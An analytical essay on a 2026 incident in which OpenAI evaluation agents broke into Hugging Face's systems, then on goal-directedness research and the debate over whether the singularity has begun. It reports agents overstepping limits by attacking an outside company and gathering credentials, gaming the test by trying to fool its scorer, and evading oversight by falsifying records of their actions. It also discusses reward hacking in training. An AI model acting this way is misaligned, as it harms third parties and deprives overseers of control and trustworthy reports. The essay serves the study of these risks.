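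In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. Wijk is Cotra's colleague at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI, which gave them the records of about 1,300 agents, including the reasoning each agent wrote as it worked. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The others ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

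### What the agents were trying to do

Some of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the 898 tasks included 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

The agents soon found a shortcut to the correct flags. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that an automated scorer would check whether they had used the specified flaw. They tried to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it, and hoped that data on Hugging Face would help. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so an agent could have got a perfect score by submitting the flag it already had.

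Wijk and colleagues used AI to label the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack around the hour when new arrivals peaked. An agent could have several motives.

| Apparent motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
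| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program the agent had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The AI classified understanding the scorer as the main motive for about 60% of these agents, and finding solutions or other agents' records as the main motive for about 30%. This differs from Fortune's July account (2026), in which the models were looking for answers. OpenAI's August summary also calls looking up solutions a primary driver.

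The labels are weak evidence for choosing between these accounts. They came from GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and the investigators had no time to check them carefully. The investigators also thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart, though the agents were trying to pass the test in either case.

The agents were persistent and worked together. Some were still attacking Hugging Face days after they had found the correct flag. One coordinating agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, which often passed on parts of the work. Some agents risked their own chance of passing to run experiments for the group. One of them still had a very large budget but thought the scorer would disqualify it anyway. It wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

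However, OpenAI had also instructed each agent to pass using only the specified flaw, and the agents treated that rule as an obstacle. One acknowledged that attacking an outside company was beyond the intended scope, then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few agents refused to take part. A search of the records found only three to six that considered alerting a person, and none did.

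A model's written reasoning may not fully explain why it acts. Here it is better evidence than usual, because the agents tried to falsify the records of their actions but showed no sign of trying to alter their written reasoning.

### Whether the agents had a goal of growth

The fourth condition raises the questions of whether a system pursues goals, whether those goals are its own, and whether they are large. The July agents pursued a goal in the sense that they steered toward an outcome and tried new methods when old ones failed. This does not settle where the goal came from or how large it was. Those two questions are separate, because a company could assign an agent a large goal, such as increasing profits without limit, and a system could have a small goal that nobody gave it.

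The August reports don't establish that the agents had a goal of growth, although some people have cited the intrusion as a sign that the singularity has begun. The closest evidence is that 66 of the 100 agents showed interest in infrastructure and credentials. OpenAI also found that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began seeking access and information that might be useful to the group.

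The coordinating agent's behaviour suggests that it sought access only as a means to an end. It was looking for a connection between Hugging Face's systems and the test. When the agents it had sent to investigate found none, the attack no longer seemed to be a priority for it. An agent with the goal of controlling as many computers as possible would have had good reason to continue.

Helping the group is closer to a large goal than passing a single test is. An agent that wanted to help all the others would have had a use for more access as long as new agents with unsolved tasks kept arriving. But only 21 of the 100 agents showed this motive, and the reports don't indicate whether any of them would have kept gathering access with nobody left to help.

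The evidence about motives is also incomplete. Wijk and colleagues examined events only up to July 13, but agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters on July 19. The investigation also did not cover whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances.

### Why a small goal can lead to resource seeking

Passing a test is a small goal because it is complete once the agent passes. Until then, Omohundro's argument that resources help with almost any goal still applies. If the task is impossible, the argument applies until the agent's budget runs out.

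An agent may also keep seeking resources because it can't be sure it has finished. Suppose it is 90% confident of passing, and each new source of information halves its remaining doubt. Its confidence rises to 95%, then 97.5%, then 98.75%. It can always gain a little more, although each gain is half the last.

Agents normally stop doing this when they have too much to lose. In July, one agent abandoned an experiment on the scorer after estimating that it had less than a 5% chance of helping and perhaps more than a 20% chance of ruining the agent's own run. An agent that can take someone else's resources without risking its own task has less reason to stop.

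A tester could distinguish a small goal from a large one by telling the agents they had succeeded. In July, OpenAI could have told all of them, truthfully, that the scorer would accept the flags they already had. Agents that wanted only to pass, or to help others pass, would have had no more reason to break into Hugging Face's systems. Any that continued would have had some other goal, possibly growth.

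The intrusion shows that a system can try to gain resources without a large goal. The agents didn't achieve resource control, because they couldn't keep what they had gained. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13.

### Measuring how hard a model tries

An agent can fail because it lacks ability or because it makes little effort. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, devised a measure that separates the two. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use the resources and capabilities it has to achieve a given goal, and calculate it as

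(actual result − result of random choices) / (best result its abilities allow − result of random choices).

A model scores 1 if it makes full use of its abilities, even if it does the task badly, and 0 if it does no better than chance.

In one task, the model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but the measurements are unreliable, so it needs several to get a good estimate. Everitt and colleagues test how well the model measures by giving it that job on its own. Suppose random pairs of blocks make towers averaging 15 cm, the model measures well enough to reach 17 cm, and its actual towers average 16 cm. It has achieved half of the possible improvement, so it scores 0.5.

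The other tasks involve dividing blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In one version the model only has to name the best arrangement. In another it also has to build the towers, while a fifth of its actions go wrong at random and passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupt it. In the hardest version the model isn't told the blocks' heights, so it also has to measure them first.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most did not make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to doing so, but they too seemed to fall somewhat short on the tasks that required measuring. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it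 started building after measuring each one once.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model. Encouraging Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they still fell well short of what its abilities allowed.

These results are a poor guide to the July agents because those agents ran on newer models, one of which was trained for persistence. The formula would also require dividing by zero on an impossible ExploitGym task, since random choices and the best possible effort both score zero if no permitted method works. Another experiment by Everitt and colleagues fits this situation better. They made a tower collapse once it reached a certain height and observed whether the model tried to rebuild it.

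Their measure also covers only the goal stated in the prompt. A model may stop measuring blocks because its training rewarded quick answers, and then it is pursuing a different goal rather than being lazy. An agent that refused to attack Hugging Face might score lower on pursuing its task, even if it refused because it was firmly committed to staying within its instructions.

### Whether long tasks make errors less coherent

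A system with a large goal would have to pursue it consistently through a lot of work. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models' failures look like the consistent pursuit of a wrong aim or more like accidents.

They had models attempt the same task many times, usually at least 30, and divided the error into bias and variance. Bias is the error in the model's typical answer, and variance is how much its answers differ from one attempt to the next. Total error is bias² + variance, and they call the share that comes from variance "error-incoherence". A model scores 0 if it makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its mistakes are all inconsistent.

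The tasks included science questions, general knowledge and programming, and the models included Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Hägele and colleagues also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer ones had more incoherent errors, although accuracy was about the same, so the result isn't only due to harder questions taking longer.

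In the Qwen3 family, larger models made more coherent errors on easy questions but tended to make less coherent errors on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are likely to resemble industrial accidents more than the pursuit of a stable wrong goal.

Error-incoherence is the proportion of a model's total error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when the model's answers become more consistent. Suppose a better model has a bias² of 1 instead of 6 and a variance of 3 instead of 4. Its total error falls from 10 to 4, but its error-incoherence rises from 40% to 75%. A high score therefore doesn't mean that a model is too erratic to pursue a goal.

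The July intrusion looks more like a consistent error, because more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main attack joined in. However, they could read one another's messages, so their choices weren't independent the way repeated answers to a question are. They were also a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched.

Hägele and colleagues allow for cases like this. Their tasks had clear correct answers, and they didn't think training had rewarded the wrong thing to any meaningful degree. Where training does reward the wrong thing, they worry that consistent errors will come to dominate as models improve. OpenAI's technical report describes such a case, in which models earned rewards for getting answers by illegitimate means and this cheating became more common as training continued.

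### Whether the goals were the agents' own

A sceptic might say that a language model has no goals of its own because they all come from its prompt. With a different prompt, the same model would produce a wedding plan instead of an attack on a program. On this view, passing the test was OpenAI's goal, and the model only produced text that suited the request.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's answer is that people can attribute a goal to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour, wherever the goal came from. A courier's destination comes from a customer, but anyone who knows it can predict that the courier will take another route if a bridge is closed. A thermostat keeps a room at a set temperature, but a single rule about when it switches on predicts its behaviour as well as attributing a goal would. No rule that simple would have predicted the variety of things the July agents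 tried, but assuming they were trying to pass predicts much of it.

The agents also did things that their original prompt doesn't explain. The prompt prohibited getting the flag in other ways, and one agent noted that it contained nothing about helping others. OpenAI traces both kinds of behaviour partly to training. Cheating had earned rewards, and the company thinks the improvised message boards came from training in which agents worked together legitimately.

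Still, many of the agents' goals were easy to change. One agent stopped because it had no permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems. Another then wrote "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline, and the first agent carried on. It may have taken the message as an instruction, in which case its goal still came from a kind of prompt. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software it uses in its products could make models more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. Because OpenAI changed both together, the result doesn't show how much the instructions alone mattered.

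Experiments could help show whether a model's goals come from its prompt or its training. Researchers could give one model many unrelated prompts, including some that forbid a particular outcome. If the model kept steering toward that outcome, the prompts couldn't be the source of the goal. If it pursued the outcome only when prompted to, the goal probably came from the prompts. Researchers could also cancel an assignment halfway through and see whether the agent stopped.

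Evidence from inside the model would also help. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines tests of behaviour in altered environments with probes, which are meant to detect what a model's internal activity represents. If probes detected the same representation of a goal under many different prompts, and altering that representation changed the model's behaviour, that would be strong evidence that training had built the goal into the weights.

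Someone who thinks that goals require feelings could accept all of this evidence and still deny that the model has goals. That disagreement doesn't affect the fourth condition, which concerns only how a system behaves. The source of a goal does matter for removing it, because a company can delete an instruction from a prompt in seconds but may have to retrain the model to remove a goal learned in training.

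## The claim in 2026 that the singularity has begun

On July 25, 2026, a few days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said on the *Relentless* podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and the AI company xAI, had been saying much the same since January. Neither defined the word, as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*. Their critics usually did, but in different ways, so several of them rejected claims that Altman and Musk may not have made.

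### Musk's evidence, from Moltbook to mathematics

*The Gentle Singularity; The Fast Takeoff* (prinz, 2026), dated January 10, already mentions Musk's claim that the singularity has begun. At the end of that month, Musk applied the claim to Moltbook, a social network whose users are AI agents. *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk* (Ma, 2026) explains that the agents ran on OpenClaw, a program that lets an AI manage its owner's calendar, shop online and send messages. The agents swapped tips on automating Android phones. One complained about its human, and another wanted private spaces where people couldn't read what agents wrote. When BitGo board member Bill Lee posted "We're in the singularity" in response to Moltbook, Musk replied "Yeah." The next day he called it "just the very early stages" and added that people use much less than a billionth of the Sun's power.

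Moltbook is poor evidence of an intelligence explosion. Ma notes that people may have written or prompted some of the most sensational posts. Even if agents wrote all of them, talking to one another would not make them better at AI research unless they kept something useful. An agent that saved a tip about phones would have modified itself only in a very shallow way, by changing its memory, and its owner would still have been paying to run it.

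Musk's remark about the Sun is true by a wide margin, since humanity uses only about a twenty-trillionth of the Sun's output. But the comparison shows only how much room there is for growth, not whether AI is causing any.

Musk later pointed to stronger evidence, citing AI systems that had hacked outside computers and solved open mathematical problems, according to Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic researcher, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 19th-century conjecture with consequences for prime numbers. Two days later, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026), Musk declared that superintelligence had unmistakably arrived and welcomed everyone to the singularity. His post did not name the model he meant. Bauschard (2026), in *We Are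 Already Entering the Singularity*, agrees with Musk's conclusion but calls the result a "claimed proof".

Ziua News' *Elon Musk ne-a urat pe X* (2026) points out that even a confirmed proof would not establish that a general superintelligence exists or that a system can improve itself without limit. The proof would be some evidence of generality, because AI research involves mathematics, but it would provide no evidence about self-modification, resource control or large goals.

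### Altman's gradual singularity

Altman had made a fuller case a year before the podcast. In an essay of June 2025, Altman's *The Gentle Singularity*, he wrote that "the takeoff has started" and described several processes that reinforce themselves:

- Researchers use AI to find better algorithms and hardware, and so to build better AI.
- AI products create economic value, which attracts money for more data centres to run AI.
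- Robots may eventually build other robots, along with chip factories and data centres.

He called people's use of AI in their research "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", but acknowledged that it is different from an AI rewriting its own code with complete autonomy. Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, therefore placed him among those who expect a slow takeoff.

If Altman is right, an intelligence explosion doesn't require any single system to meet all four conditions. AI systems do more and more of the research, investors supply the money, and companies choose the goals. This is close to Hanson's picture of growth spread across an economy, and a critic can't refute Altman's claim by showing that no model owns its computers.

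But the account makes it hard to say when the singularity begins. Altman wrote that it happens "bit by bit", along an exponential curve that looks vertical ahead and flat behind. If a quantity doubles every year and stands at 1 today, it has grown by about 0.97 in the past five years and will grow by 31 in the next five. Growth over the next five years is always 32 times growth over the past five, so no point on the curve is special. The neuroscientist Anil Seth told Live Science that, for this reason, the impression of being at a critical point is bad evidence of being at one. This is a good objection to Altman's announcement on the podcast that "This is the moment", but Altman had already made nearly the same observation about the curve in his essay.

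Altman also predicted that technological progress would keep accelerating. An exact exponential would fit that prediction, but its doubling time is constant, so on its own it would not be the kind of explosion that requires *r* above 1.

### Fixed weights and borrowed goals

Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter replied to Altman in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026). They used a definition they attribute to Vinge, in which machines exceed human intelligence and improve themselves so quickly that people can no longer predict or control what happens. They argued that current AI neither exceeds human intelligence nor improves itself in this way.

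Their first argument is that a model's weights stay fixed while people use it, so the model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from doing so. This is a good reply to anyone who took the intrusion as evidence of self-improvement. But a series of models with fixed weights could produce an intelligence explosion if each one built a better successor.

Riemer and Peter are more persuasive about who starts the process. They accept that AI generates training data, adjusts prompts and improves scaffolds, but they say it does so inside training and engineering loops that people initiate. If so, the systems lack full self-direction. OpenAI and Anthropic describe their own research in much the same way.

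They also argue that models pursue only the goals people give them, since an agent's software has to store the goal and feed it back to the model at every step. As the July agents showed, a goal that people supply can still steer an agent's behaviour, and we can't tell how large a goal is from where it came from.

Riemer and Peter's remaining argument doesn't fall under any of the four conditions. They deny that human and machine intelligence can be ranked on a single scale, because AI drafts contracts better than nearly everyone but fails at things any child can do. The generality condition avoids this problem because it doesn't require an overall ranking. If they are right that the comparison makes no sense, nothing could ever count as machines surpassing human intelligence, and that would be a reason to abandon their definition of the singularity regardless of what AI can do.

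### Independence and all-round ability

Brian Jackson, a research director at Info-Tech Research Group, set a different standard for the singularity in an interview for Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (2026). He expects it to involve people losing control of an AI that sets its own goals and can sustain itself. The July models had escaped their test environment, but they were working on a task people had given them, and OpenAI could still shut them down.

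None of Jackson's requirements involves improvement. An agent that escaped, decided to sell stamps online and paid for its own server for decades would meet his standard even if it never got better at anything, so no intelligence explosion is needed. His standard would also exclude an explosion inside a company that supplied the goals and the computers.

Marcus concluded that AI met none of the several definitions he considered. People can still switch it off, and he notes that a person at OpenAI launched the July test without the company's ordinary safeguards. AI has not brought general abundance or merged with human brains, and he thinks the future is still foreseeable enough. He also compared AI with Good's ultraintelligent machine, using ten tasks from a bet he had made with the researcher Miles Brundage 18 months earlier. According to Live Science, the tasks include writing an Oscar-quality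 screenplay, drafting a persuasive legal brief without inventing cases, and making a discovery worthy of a Nobel prize. By his count, AI could do at most two.

In November the AI pioneer Yann LeCun answered Musk with an even more practical test, according to El Cronista. He said that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, and that robots can't match what an untrained eight-year-old can do.

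Marcus and LeCun both require more ability than an intelligence explosion needs, since a system can improve AI without writing films or driving cars.

| Criterion | Raised by | Closest condition | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights that change during use | Riemer and Peter | Self-modification | Excludes building a successor |
| Goals of its own | Riemer and Peter, Jackson | Goal direction | Concerns the goal's source, not its size |
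| Ability to sustain itself | Jackson | Resource control | Little or none |
| Escape from human control | Jackson, Marcus | Resource control, in part | An AI could pay its own way and still obey people |
| Expert ability in many fields | Marcus | Generality | Includes work irrelevant to AI research |
| Driving and manual skill | LeCun | Generality, in part | Matters mainly for producing hardware |
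| Superiority on a single scale of intelligence | Riemer and Peter, who reject it | None | Ranks minds instead of listing jobs |
| Abundance, merger with brains, an unforeseeable future | Marcus | None | Describes effects on people |

### One test and two verdicts

The two South African experts TechCentral interviewed, Sidley and Rosman, agree that the test is recursive self-improvement. Sidley thinks it has begun, but Rosman does not.

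In August, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* described full recursive self-improvement as AI repeatedly helping to build more powerful successors with minimal human guidance, and reported that the industry had not achieved it. People still chose the research goals, checked the results and oversaw the computers. Of the four conditions, this definition requires self-modification, directed by the AI itself, and probably generality. It does not require resource control or a large goal.

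Those facts favour Rosman if "begun" means that people have stopped directing the work, and Sidley if it means only that AI contributes usefully to the next model, which it did well before 2026. An intermediate standard would be whether the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself. Sidley and Rosman could then disagree about how strong the feedback is, but the estimates from Anthropic's data are too uncertain to say with confidence who is right.

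Someone can reject the label and still expect fast progress. Rosman (2026) warned in November, in *AI is advancing faster than our plans to manage its consequences*, that governments were dangerously underestimating how quickly AI could automate cognitive work.

The Cambridge computer scientist Jon Crowcroft nearly agrees with Altman on the facts. He told Live Science that the point at which AI improves mainly by coding and optimising itself is "slowly arriving", which is roughly Bostrom's crossover. But he regards talk of the singularity as hype, and compares AI-assisted development to making tools with flint or writing software with a compiler. A compiler that compiles itself soon runs out of gains, so the comparison would fail if each new AI model kept making the next improvement easier to find.

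The heads of AI companies use different terms for what is happening. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind speaks of the "foothills of the singularity", and Axios reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers "the AI exponential". Much of the argument with Jackson is also about wording. He and Altman could agree that AI is speeding up research and that OpenAI can still shut its models down, yet disagree about whether to call this the singularity. But a definition can't settle the factual questions of whether people could stop a model that resisted and how much of the speed-up comes from AI.

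### What would change their minds

Marcus and LeCun come closest to naming such an observation in advance. Marcus would lose his main counterexample if AI completed all ten of his tasks, and LeCun would lose his if AI drove safely in all conditions. Some of Marcus's tasks, such as writing a screenplay that deserves an Oscar, would still need a judge because people disagree about what meets the standard.

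Riemer, Peter and Jackson's criteria imply some experiments, though none of the three describes one. A model that started and directed its own training without anyone's instruction would address Riemer and Peter's objection to human-initiated loops, but not their rejection of a single ladder. An AI that chose its own project and kept running after its owner tried to shut it down would meet Jackson's standard.

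The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan says more explicitly what would overturn his view. In AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he argues that AI is a normal technology unless a discontinuity occurs, for instance through recursive self-improvement. But he says that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. So mass employment would not convince him that no explosion had happened inside a laboratory, whereas Marcus treats companies' rehiring of staff as evidence that the singularity has not arrived.

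Seth told Live Science that people will be able to identify the singularity only in hindsight. If he is right, no single result in 2026 could show whether it has begun, and the most useful step now is to record research speed, spending and AI's share of the work.

Musk and Altman have not said what would make them withdraw the claim. Quiroz-Gutierrez observes that, on Altman's gradual view, people could treat each new capability as another sign that the transformation has arrived. Altman's essay forecasts systems with novel insights in 2026 and robots doing real-world tasks in 2027, but both could come true without AI speeding up its own development. A fairer test would measure the feedback he describes. If AI did more of the research every year while each improvement still took as long as the last and cost more, that would be good evidence the self-improvement had stayed larval.
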